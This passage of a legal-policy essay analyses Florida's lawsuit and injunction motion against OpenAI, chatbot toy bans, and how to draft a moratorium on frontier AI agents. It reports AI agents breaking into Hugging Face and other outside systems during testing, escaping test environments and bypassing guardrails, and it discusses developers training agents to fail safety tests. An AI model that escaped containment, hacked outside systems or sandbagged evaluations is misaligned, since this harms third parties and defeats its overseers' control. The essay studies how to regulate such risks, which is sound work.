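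The Oklahoma court's point about control is much weaker when applied to ChatGPT. Johnson & Johnson couldn't recall a pill from a patient's cabinet, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can change or withdraw it overnight. A developer that lets people download its model gives up that control and would have a better defense. The law could therefore favor releasing models this way, even though downloaded models may be harder to stop and so riskier.

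The point about public rights is harder for a state to answer. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, he suffers a personal injury, and even a thousand such injuries may still not amount to interference with a public right. Attacks by AI agents on shared software or public health systems come closer to interfering with something that everyone uses.

### Florida's complaint

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the state court for Highlands County. The state had reviewed the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University in 2025. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts:

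- Four counts under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, as well as the collection of young children's data in breach of federal privacy rules.
- Two counts allege negligence and gross negligence.
- Two counts of strict liability allege a defective design and a failure to warn.
- One count, against OpenAI but not Altman, alleges fraudulent claims that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers.
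- The last count alleges a public nuisance.

Attorney General James Uthmeier blames ChatGPT for several deaths in Florida, for encouraging suicide and violence, and for addiction and "cognitive decline" among teenagers. He says tens of thousands of Florida's users are under 13. OpenAI disputes the most serious of these allegations. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, the company called the shooting a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT was responsible.

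The design-defect count compares danger and value most plainly. Paragraph 267 alleges that the risks of ChatGPT's design outweigh its benefits to users and the general public in Florida. The next paragraph alleges that the defendants themselves believe ChatGPT could cause human extinction, and adds that "these dangers outweigh any potential benefits".

That argument compares the danger of future AI systems with the value of current ones. When Altman and others warn about extinction, they generally mean systems much more capable than the chatbots Floridians were using in June. If the state counts the danger of future systems, it should count their benefits too.

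In paragraph 269, the state compares more similar things, claiming that deaths, addiction and cognitive decline already outweigh the benefits of having a chatbot. Even this is doubtful for ChatGPT as a whole. The state says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If 3 million people each gained $100 a year from it, the total benefit would be $300m. At the Consumer Product Safety Commission's value of $8.7m per life, it would take more than 34 deaths a year to equal that. Other injuries would count too, and the argument is much stronger for children considered separately, but the state doesn't attempt the calculation in its complaint.

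The state then says that OpenAI could have avoided the harm with a different design and still had a working chatbot. It makes sense to plead this, because product liability law often requires plaintiffs to show an alternative design. But the argument suggests that the court should make OpenAI fix ChatGPT rather than stop building models. In any case, the state seeks only damages under this count.

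In its first count, the state alleges that OpenAI's practices meet all three parts of the unfairness test, including that their benefits do not outweigh the injuries. If the state proved all three, the court could forbid the practices.

At the end of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General requests remedies that include damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and permanent orders against unlawful practices, misleading safety claims and the improper collection of children's data. He does not request a halt to the development of new models.

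OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law because the complaint relied on federal privacy rules for children. On July 10, Florida asked the court to send it back to state court, saying that all its claims arose under state law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Judge Aileen Cannon agreed with the state and had returned the case by September 10 (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

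The question of which court should hear the case had taken up three months. During that time, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI released a much more capable model.

### The motion to stop new models

On September 28, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. Tom's Hardware lists six orders that he wants. Only one of them concerns new models:

| Order requested | Nearest allegation in the June complaint | How well they match |
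|---|---|---|
| Develop no AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval | OpenAI designed ChatGPT without adequate safety testing | Poorly, since the order covers every future model |
| Stop providing ChatGPT to minors in Florida | Children can use a dangerous product without proper age checks or parental consent | Fairly well, though the order would also exclude teenagers whose parents consent |
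| Stop collecting data from Florida children under 13 without notice, consent, review and security | OpenAI collects such data unlawfully | Almost exactly |
| Stop describing ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable | OpenAI misleads the public about all three | Almost exactly |
| Stop giving its services false human attributes | ChatGPT uses emotional language to win users' trust | Well |
| Stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | ChatGPT has features that promote compulsive use | Well |

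Most of the evidence for the order on new models comes from events shortly before June or after it. *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier cites the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal. Uthmeier also relies on a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models misbehaved, for example by bypassing guardrails or escaping a test environment.

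Walker and Lotz (2026) point out in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the incidents vary in severity, and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The few known attacks on outsiders are better evidence for a halt than the tens of thousands of other incidents.

Uthmeier also cites statements by OpenAI's own leaders. Paul Christiano, who had just joined its board, said in September that there was "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that OpenAI was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control.

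Uthmeier concludes from such statements that the defendants have endorsed his request and "asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors tie him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Uthmeier invited Altman to join the motion.

OpenAI did not. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it wanted to work with Florida and other states on rules for the entire industry rather than for one company. Three days before the motion, OpenAI had announced that training, testing and tool use for its most capable models remained paused, and that it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards.

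Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the motion as under deliberation and records no ruling.

### Whether OpenAI has endorsed a halt

Uthmeier's argument from endorsement is mostly wrong, because a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still oppose it for itself alone. Stopping all the leading developers would let each keep its place in the market and make the public safer. If OpenAI alone stopped, it might lose customers to a rival whose models are equally dangerous, and the public would gain little.

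The statements are still useful evidence. A developer that calls the danger speculative will have trouble explaining why one of its own board members thinks it is near. A judge who knows little about AI may reasonably give such an admission more weight than the testimony of either side's hired experts.

However, if a frank warning helps a state shut down the company that gave it, other companies' lawyers will advise their executives to keep quiet. Ramakrishnan raised the same worry about internal safety research. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring developers to disclose serious risks, so that silence would no longer protect them.

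OpenAI's pause also helps Florida. Stopping voluntarily doesn't normally prevent an injunction, because the defendant could start again. The stalker's account was already suspended when the San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep it locked. A court could similarly order OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until someone independent has checked the new safeguards. The order would be a small burden on the company if the safeguards are as good as it says they must be.

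But that would be a much narrower order than the one Uthmeier wants. OpenAI paused only its most capable models, while he would stop it from developing any model without outside approval. His order could cover a small model that transcribes speech.

### How the motion fares on each point

Florida is most likely to succeed on its deception claims, because a judge can compare OpenAI's advertising with the evidence without forming a view on the future of AI. The state alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as keeping teenagers "safe by default" while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was unsafe for them.

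Claims over the university shooting are harder because the gunman directly caused the deaths and any contribution by ChatGPT was indirect. Victims and their families have brought their own suits in federal court. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of them, arguing that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. In November, OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss amended suits, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

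The legal wrong is least clear for the development of new models. Florida's trade practices act applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something of value. A model in training is not yet being offered to anyone. The state could reply that OpenAI trains models to sell them, and that the state's complaint already objects to designing a product without adequate safety testing. That argument is reasonable, but it reads a consumer protection statute very broadly.

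Public nuisance is more promising because it doesn't require a sale. But Florida asks the court to declare only that the marketing, promotion, sale and distribution of ChatGPT in the state are a nuisance. Its complaint doesn't mention agents that break into other companies' computers during training or testing. Florida would do better to amend the complaint and describe those attacks as a separate nuisance.

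Uthmeier argues that the state does not have to show irreparable harm under the trade practices act. He says it has to show only a "clear legal right" to an injunction, which it can do by showing that it will probably win. Courts often relax the irreparable harm requirement for a public authority enforcing a statute, reasoning that the legislature has already decided that violations harm the public.

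If the court accepts this test, it will help Florida most with the orders on advertising and children's data, where the violation is fairly clear. It will help least with new models, because the court would consider only whether OpenAI is breaking the law. That is the state's weakest argument about new models, and its best is the size of the danger.

Under the ordinary test, the court would have to decide how likely the harm is. A catastrophe would certainly be irreparable, but Christiano's "meaningful risk" does not establish that one is likely. The evidence for more break-ins is stronger. Agents had attacked outside systems repeatedly within a few months, and in September another got past the controls on a training system and reached a public chatbot. Even under the strict standard from Wilsonville, a judge could find further incidents highly probable if OpenAI resumed training without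 better safeguards.

Damages would be inadequate for suicides and for any catastrophe, and the penalties in the act are too small to deter a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200m, while the state says investors value OpenAI at more than $850bn. Damages would work much better for ordinary hacking losses, since a company can usually calculate what it spent repairing its systems. That weakens the case for an injunction based on break-ins alone, unless they expose private records or endanger essential services.

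The balance of hardships depends on how long the halt lasts. While OpenAI's own pause continues, an order that matches it adds very little hardship. If the case is still awaiting trial a year later, the same order could cost the company billions of dollars and keep useful models from the public. A judge could limit that hardship by setting an early date to review the order instead of leaving it in place until the case ends.

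In weighing the public interest, the court would hear mainly from Florida and OpenAI, although the order would also affect patients, businesses and researchers who are not in the case. The order might apply only within Florida, because the relevant part of the act provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Free speech protections and federal law could limit the order further.

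### A halt to future models for harm from existing ones

The worst mismatch in Florida's motion is between the harm and the remedy. Models that OpenAI has not built yet played no part in the deaths in Florida. If the court only stopped new development, ChatGPT would remain available to adults in its present form, with all the faults that the state describes.

A court order requiring a third party to approve new models could make a chatbot harder to repair. Developers often improve a chatbot's response to suicidal users by training the model further. If a retrained version counts as a new model, OpenAI would need a third party's approval before making ChatGPT safer. The court could avoid this by exempting safety fixes, but it would then have to decide which changes qualify.

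The order on minors fits the alleged harm much better, because it would keep the people at risk away from the product. But it may still go further than the evidence supports. In October, Florida asked another court to order stronger protections for children on Meta's platforms, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The judge in the OpenAI case might order similar protections, such as age checks and parental consent, instead of excluding every minor.

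To halt future development, a court needs evidence that development itself is dangerous, and the attacks on outsiders provide some. They happened while OpenAI was training or testing agents, so a customer's misuse did not cause them. The appropriate order would forbid OpenAI to train or test its most capable agents with access to tools until an independent expert had confirmed that the agents could not reach outside systems. Meanwhile, OpenAI could keep repairing ChatGPT and developing less dangerous models.

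Such an order would resemble the one in Wilsonville, which stopped the burial of waste above a mine but left the company free to bury it somewhere suitable. Florida would have to show how the attacks threaten its own residents, perhaps through hospitals or businesses that depend on shared software, but it would not have to persuade a judge that the next model might cause human extinction.

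## Defining the class and writing the terms of the halt

A judge who ordered OpenAI to stop testing its most capable agents with access to tools would have to decide which agents count as most capable, whether repairing an old model counts as developing a new one, and what evidence the company would need to resume testing. A legislature that halts a whole class of systems has to make the same decisions while also anticipating companies it doesn't know about.

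### A toy law, a store ban and a Senate bill

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 867, Senator Steve Padilla's bill to place a four-year halt on toys containing companion chatbots. AI plush toys had explained how to light matches and find knives, and had talked about sex (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, 2026). Three of the four chatbot toys a consumer group tested ran on some version of ChatGPT, even though OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 867*, 2026). The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1 (LegiScan, *CA SB867*, 2026).

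The Federal Trade Commission's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is older and binds one company. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the company did not test the system's accuracy, train its staff properly or check whether the system would harm some racial groups more than others, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology*. Rite Aid settled in December 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge had to decide whether a halt was justified.

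Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), and sent an amended version to the full Senate on May 11. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. The ban itself would have no end date, so it is a prohibition rather than a moratorium, but its drafters faced most of the same problems that drafters of a moratorium face.

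| | California toy law | Rite Aid order | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Toys for children under 16 that include a companion chatbot | Facial recognition for security or surveillance | AI companions |
| Forbidden act | Making or selling them | Using it in stores or on shopping sites | Letting minors use them |
| Whom it binds | Everyone | Rite Aid and businesses it controls | Anyone who offers an AI companion to the public |
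| How it ends | On January 1, 2031 | After five years, if Rite Aid has evidence of accuracy | It doesn't |

### What puts a system in the class

A drafter can define a class in at least five ways, and each one goes wrong differently:

| Basis | Example of a class | What it wrongly catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A huge model that only translates | A small model that learned to hack by copying a large one |
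| Measured capability | Agents that break into a test network unaided | A security firm's tool for finding its clients' weak points | An agent that does badly on the test and well elsewhere |
| Function | Chatbots that act as a friend | A tutor that remembers a pupil and encourages her | A toy that forgets every conversation but explains how to light matches |
| Intended user | Talking toys for children | A doll that helps a child with a stammer practice speaking | A talking bear sold to adult collectors that ends up in nurseries |
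| Missing safeguard | Agents tested without isolation from the internet | An agent too weak to do any damage | An agent whose isolation doesn't work |

The great attraction of compute is that a developer knows before training whether its model will fall in the class. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the line that California's 2025 law on frontier developers uses. If the developer cuts the data to 16 trillion tokens, the total falls to 9.6 × 10²⁵ and the model escapes, though it is probably almost as capable.

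Training methods also improve. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need only about 6 × 10²⁴ by the end of a four-year halt. Compute is therefore better for deciding who must take a test than who must stop.

Measured capability is a better indicator of danger, but nobody can measure a model that doesn't exist yet, so a halt on training would have to rely on forecasts or on tests partway through.

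The wording matters too. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) records an objection from a coalition led by a technology trade group that a company would be liable if its model gave ordinary weight-loss tips to a girl who hadn't told it about her eating disorder. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots.

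A chatbot that writes freely can occasionally produce almost any answer, so a capability test should measure how often it gives harmful ones. A bill could require, for example, fewer than one harmful answer in 10,000 test conversations.

SB 867 defines its class mainly by function. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) covers a chatbot that responds much as a person would and can keep its user company, for instance by seeming human and sustaining a relationship across conversations. This definition fits the worry that a child will become too attached to a toy. It poorly fits the worry about matches and knives, because a bear can tell a child where the knives are without remembering earlier conversations. A manufacturer could probably remove the memory and keep selling the bear.

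Defining the class by function was also difficult in the GUARD Act. According to Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025), the original bill covered any chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. The amended version covers only chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship and also either show lasting affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures or present themselves as a continuing character. This definition is narrower, but it might still cover a homework helper that responds kindly to an unhappy pupil every evening. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups have called the bill's language overly broad.

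California defined the class by both function and intended user, covering toys with companion chatbots made for children, and legislators changed the age limit twice. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots (SB 867) was introduced* (2026), the January version covered toys for children aged 12 or younger. By May the limit was under 18, and the final law covers toys for children under 16. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argued in March that the bill was too broad and would keep potentially beneficial technology from children.

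A less obvious amendment probably matters more. Earlier versions covered products "designed or intended" for children's play, and the final one covers products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for it. Marketing is easier to prove than intention, because a manufacturer can't easily deny an advertisement that shows a six-year-old hugging a toy bear.

Defining the class by a missing safeguard lets each developer leave it by adding the safeguard. This works best when engineers already know of an effective safeguard. If they don't, the definition either halts everyone or lets companies continue after adding a useless precaution.

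For frontier agents, the best approach is probably to combine several of these criteria. Developers would have to get an agent tested if it used a lot of compute. An agent with bad results would fall into the class, and the halt would apply to it only if it lacked proper isolation.

### Which act to stop

A halt should apply at the point where the danger to outsiders begins. A talking toy bear harms nobody while it is still in the factory, so the obvious act to stop is the sale. SB 867 also bans manufacture, which makes enforcement easier but stops California factories from making the bears for other states. Families may keep the toys they already own.

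Software makes "sale" harder to define, because a company could sell a toy bear without a chatbot and add one later. National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) warns companies to check for chatbots that reach a toy through a separate module or a paired app, and to keep records of later changes. SB 867 doesn't mention updates. A court might decide that a toy "includes" a chatbot only if the chatbot was present at the time of sale, so a drafter should also prohibit activating one in a toy already sold.

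A halt on releasing agents would come too late, because the attack on Hugging Face happened before anyone could buy the agents involved. The narrow order suggested for OpenAI, against training or testing agents that can reach external computers, would work equally well for a whole class of agents.

By contrast, an amendment narrowed the GUARD Act. One of its original criminal offenses applied to anyone who would "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot while knowing or recklessly ignoring the risk that it would solicit minors for sexual conduct. The amended bill applies only to making a chatbot publicly available. This is reasonable for companions, since a chatbot that no child can reach won't hurt a child. The same amendment to a halt on hacking agents would exempt the stage before public release, which is the most dangerous.

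Internal use is the easiest act to overlook. If a statute stops only training and sale, a developer could finish a powerful model the day before the halt and use it to help write the next one without ever selling it. Few proposals deal with this. According to Lau and colleagues, Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, but it would not halt the practice.

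A legislature can also halt individual features without halting the whole system. On October 28, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that forbids 12 chatbot features for minors. A chatbot may not claim to be human, imply a personal relationship with a child, encourage secrecy, or use health information the child shared in an earlier session. It also may not engage in "flattery or sycophancy", which the law doesn't define, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. A tutoring chatbot that praises a mediocre essay might break the law. Tech:NYC, an industry group, complained of "vague language" (Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026)).

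Stopping a feature gives up the least public value but needs the most precise wording. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers targeted safeguards to blanket bans so that children keep the useful tools. California took a similar approach to chatbots on screens. On the day he signed the toy law, Newsom signed another that requires companion chatbot operators to assess risks and, in some cases, to tell parents when a child threatens self-harm (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). A child who can't have a talking toy may therefore talk to much the same model on a tablet. The difference in treatment is defensible because toys reach children as young as three, but it limits how much the halt can achieve.

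### Exceptions for research, defense and existing systems

The exceptions in the Rite Aid order are good because they depend on what a system does. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) exempts ordinary security cameras, systems that identify the company's own staff with their consent, and systems used only for medical care with the patient's consent. A camera that started matching faces to a list of suspects would lose its exemption.

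SB 867 has no exception for research. If a California university built ten talking toy bears to test safeguards, it would arguably "manufacture" forbidden toys. That is a serious omission in a law meant to allow time for better safety rules, because writing those rules requires evidence. A better version would let researchers build a few prototypes that are not for sale, with parents' consent and an ethics board's approval.

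Defensive hacking needs an exception too. A hospital might want an agent to break into its network so that its staff can repair the weak points. The exception should cover that test if the hospital has agreed to it, but it should not exempt the agent for other uses.

The exception for military work should be narrower than developers will ask for. If a statute exempted every company with a defense contract, most of the largest developers could carry on as before. The statute should exempt only work done under the contract, on computers separate from the company's other systems. The resulting model should have to meet the exit condition before the company sells it to anyone else.

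Legislators must also decide when a halt should apply to existing systems. SB 867 takes effect on January 1, 2027, which lets stores sell talking toys for one more Christmas. This spares them a loss on stock they bought lawfully, but it puts more of the toys in homes. The GUARD Act is much stricter with existing users. On the day it took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every companion account until the user proved they were an adult. Teenagers who rely on a companion could lose it overnight, so a gradual withdrawal with crisis support would be safer.

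An exemption for frontier models already on the market would give developers a reason to release unfinished models before the deadline. A legislature could reduce the rush by exempting only models released before the bill was introduced. It should also let developers fix exempt models, or the halt would leave those models' faults in place.

### When the halt ends and who has to prove what

SB 867 ends on a fixed date, January 1, 2031. Padilla wanted four years for safety rules to catch up, but the law doesn't require anyone to write them. A company that builds a demonstrably safe toy in 2028 still has to wait, because filters, parental controls and certificates don't exempt a toy from the halt. Unless the legislature acts, the toys become legal again in 2031 even if nobody has made them safer.

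The Rite Aid order handles this better by combining a date with a condition. The FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* is dated March 5, 2024, so its five-year ban on facial recognition runs to about March 2029. After that, Rite Aid may use facial recognition only if it has "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the results are likely to be accurate. It must test the system before using it and at least once a year, under conditions like those in its stores. It must also stop using the system if it has reason to believe that errors could cause substantial harm and it can't promptly fix the problem.

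The weakness is that Rite Aid judges its own evidence. The same order requires an independent assessor to check the company's data security every two years, according to Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition*, and facial recognition deserved at least as much scrutiny.

Whoever has the burden of proof will often lose, because the evidence will settle nothing. Suppose a statute lets a toy back on sale if it gives a harmful answer in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, and a laboratory finds no harmful answers in 3,000 tests. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean result in n tests is

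(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that all n tests are clean falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n, which here is 1 in 1,000. So the laboratory can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which proves neither that the toy meets the standard nor that it fails. The halt therefore ends if the state has to prove danger, but if the manufacturer has to prove safety, the halt continues until it has about 30,000 clean tests.

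Plaintiffs normally bear the burden of proof in tort cases, but here it should fall on the manufacturer, which can run the tests cheaply and gains most from passing them. The tests have to resemble real conversations, and the standard should depend on how many people use the product. If toys held a million conversations a day and gave a harmful answer in 1 of every 10,000, they would give 100 harmful answers a day.

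How strong the proof should be depends on what a mistake would cost. A halt should end when

p × L < (1 − p) × K

where p is now the chance that the class is still too dangerous, L the loss from ending the halt wrongly and K the loss from continuing it wrongly. The usual civil standard, more likely than not, makes sense only if the two losses are equal. If ending a toy halt too early would cost $45m and keeping it too long would cost $5m, the manufacturer should have to bring p below 10%. For the frontier model in the earlier example, which could cause a $1tn catastrophe, p would have to fall below 0.4%.

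No test available today could show with that much confidence that a frontier model is safe, so an exit condition that required a "safe" model would turn the moratorium into a prohibition. The legislature should instead set a condition that engineers can check, such as whether an agent can escape its test environment, and accept that other risks will remain.

Someone then has to certify that the developer has met the condition. An auditor chosen by the developer will want to be hired again, and an agency may lack the expertise. A sensible compromise is for the state to choose the evaluator and the developer to pay. The statute should set a deadline for the decision and let a judge review it, so that an evaluator can't prolong the halt by doing nothing.

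### Penalties and claims for earlier harm

California relies on private lawsuits to enforce its toy law. Someone injured by a violation can ask for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of her actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Suppose a company earns $40 on each illegal toy, and one buyer in 100 wins $1,000. The company expects to pay $10 a toy plus legal fees, so it may keep selling. The injunction is the stronger threat, because a company that ignored one would be in contempt of court. Large retailers will probably obey the law anyway, but a small foreign seller might not.

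The GUARD Act would let the US attorney general seek up to $250,000 per violation, up from $100,000 in the original bill. If a court counted each of 10,000 minors as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5bn. State attorneys general could ask only for injunctions. For a halt on training, a penalty based on what the developer spent would deter a large developer better than a fixed sum.

A halt doesn't compensate people whom a product has already hurt, so they should still be able to claim damages. The statute should make this explicit, or a developer may argue that the legislature chose a halt instead of damages. The GUARD Act would preserve state laws at least as protective as its own rules, but it doesn't specifically mention damages claims. Proof that a developer broke a halt also doesn't settle a damages claim. According to National Law Review, a violation of SB 867 wouldn't automatically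 prove a design defect in California.

The end date creates another gap, because pending lawsuits that depend on a statute may fail when it expires unless the legislature has preserved them. SB 867 does not preserve them, so a company that sold illegal toy bears in December 2030 might escape liability by delaying the case for a month.

### A specimen clause

The hypothetical state statute below would halt only the training, testing or use of hacking agents that can connect to other people's computers.

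| Term | Wording | Where a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Class | A "covered agent" is an AI system that has broken into a computer in the state's standard test without step-by-step human direction, or that its developer trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has not submitted for that test. | It trains the agent to fail the test, or copies a large model's skills into a small one that it never submits. |
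| Act | No developer may train, test or internally use a covered agent that can send data to a computer outside the developer's control. | It claims to control rented servers that also reach the internet, or moves the work to another state. |
| Exception | A developer may test the security of a computer whose owner has agreed in writing. | It gets a friendly company's consent and lets the agent wander into connected networks. |
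| End | The halt ends for a developer when an evaluator, chosen by the attorney general and paid by the developer, certifies that the agent failed to escape in 3,000 varied attempts. It ends for everyone after two years. | It builds barriers against the attempts it expects, or waits two years. |
| Penalty | A developer that violates this section, and any company that controls it, owes the state three times the market price of the computing used. A court may also order the developer to stop. Cases over violations survive the end of the halt. | It hides part of the computing in another company's accounts. |
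| Damages | This section limits no claim for damages, and obeying it is no defense to one. | It puts the work in a subsidiary that could never pay the victims. |

The evaluator could close one gap by keeping its escape attempts secret, and the legislature could close another by making parent companies liable for damages as well as penalties. The number of attempts also has to be chosen carefully, because even after 3,000 failed attempts, the chance of escape could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. A developer that ran 10,000 sessions a day might then have ten escapes a day. A second barrier that failed as rarely, for unrelated reasons, would reduce that to about one every hundred days.

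Location is a much harder problem to fix, because a developer could train the same agent in the next state, and the agent could attack a hospital in the first state from there.

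## Legal limits on halting AI development

If a state tried to close that gap by halting training beyond its borders, developers would object that the state has no power there, that federal law overrides the halt, that the halt violates free speech, and that the state owes them compensation. The strength of these objections depends mostly on which act the state halts and on whether a judge or a legislature orders the halt.

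### Training in another state

The US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states. The Supreme Court infers from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, or burden interstate trade far more than the benefit to its own people justifies.

In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in very small pens or from their offspring. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa had to change their barns or lose California customers. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge. California held its own farmers to the same rule, and the justices refused to strike down a state law merely because it changes how people do business in other states.

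Florida could copy this approach by forbidding anyone to sell a model in the state unless an outside expert had approved the safeguards during training, wherever the training took place. But a developer could stop selling there instead. If it earned $1bn a year in Florida, it would pay $100m for the checks, but it wouldn't suspend all its training if that cost $5bn. A sales rule can therefore change how companies train models but will rarely stop them from training.

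A direct ban on training in California is more vulnerable to legal challenge. The majority in *Ross* distinguished an Illinois law that regulated share sales with no connection to Illinois.

Florida's request that a court stop OpenAI from developing new models has the same weakness. The orders Florida wants on minors and children's data would apply only in Florida, but the one on new models has no geographical limit, according to WLRN's list. Tom's Hardware doubts that the motion has force outside the state. But the phrase "effective throughout the state" in Florida's trade practices act may mean only that a judge in Highlands County can bind a business in Miami. The phrase also doesn't limit the state's separate public nuisance claim.

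A court with power over a company can order it to do or stop doing something in another state. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Floridians, so a Florida judge can hear claims that ChatGPT harmed them, and could fine the company for ignoring an order. California's courts might not help enforce a temporary order, since states generally have to respect only each other's final judgments.

OpenAI would have a better argument that Florida was imposing its policy on the whole country. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury awarded a man $4m in punitive damages because BMW hadn't told him it had repainted his new car. The US Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish BMW in order to change what it lawfully did in other states. If California allows training without outside approval, OpenAI can similarly argue that Florida may not punish it in order to change how it trains models in California.

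Florida could reply that it is protecting its own residents. In 1907 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia was entitled to an injunction against Tennessee smelters whose fumes were destroying Georgia's forests. An AI agent that hacks computers can also do damage across a state line. That is a good reason to let Florida seek an order against training agents that have access to outside computers, but not an order stopping OpenAI from training a model on a sealed network.

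### Federal power over state halts

Federal statutes override conflicting state laws, and agency rules can do so if Congress has given the agency that power. An executive order can't override state laws alone, so President Trump's order of December 2025 works indirectly. The Justice Department's task force can sue states, but it has to persuade a judge that their laws conflict with existing federal law. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

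In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's AI Act "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center thinks the agency has no authority to do this. The center has the better argument as long as there are so few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with.

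Political pressure has been more effective. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A bill to halt training would presumably meet more resistance.

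The FRONTIER Act would be a firmer basis for overriding state law. Under it, states could not add "new substantive obligations" of their own about what developers disclose about risks, how outsiders audit them, or which incidents they report. Read literally, this wouldn't affect a state law that simply banned training for two years. But it might override a law that let developers resume after passing an outside audit, even though that is the more sensible kind of moratorium. Trahan's November revision would avoid this result.

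The bill would also preserve generally applicable law and state rules that protect minors. Florida's suit relies on both, so it would probably survive. However, OpenAI could argue that court-ordered approval of new models amounts to an audit requirement.

Federal law could still defeat parts of the suit. Judge Cannon ruled only on which court should hear it, and state judges must also apply federal law. The federal children's privacy statute, for instance, bars inconsistent state liability, but the order Florida requests on children's data seems to follow the federal rules closely enough to avoid a conflict.

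Keith reports that Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, objects to differing state rules because they are especially costly for small businesses and may lead some services to leave a state. This is a reasonable argument against 50 different definitions of a companion chatbot. It also applies to halts on training, which achieve little if developers can move. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposes broad federal preemption, but even he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The best argument for a state halt on training is that Congress hasn't acted.

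### Section 230 and a company's own words

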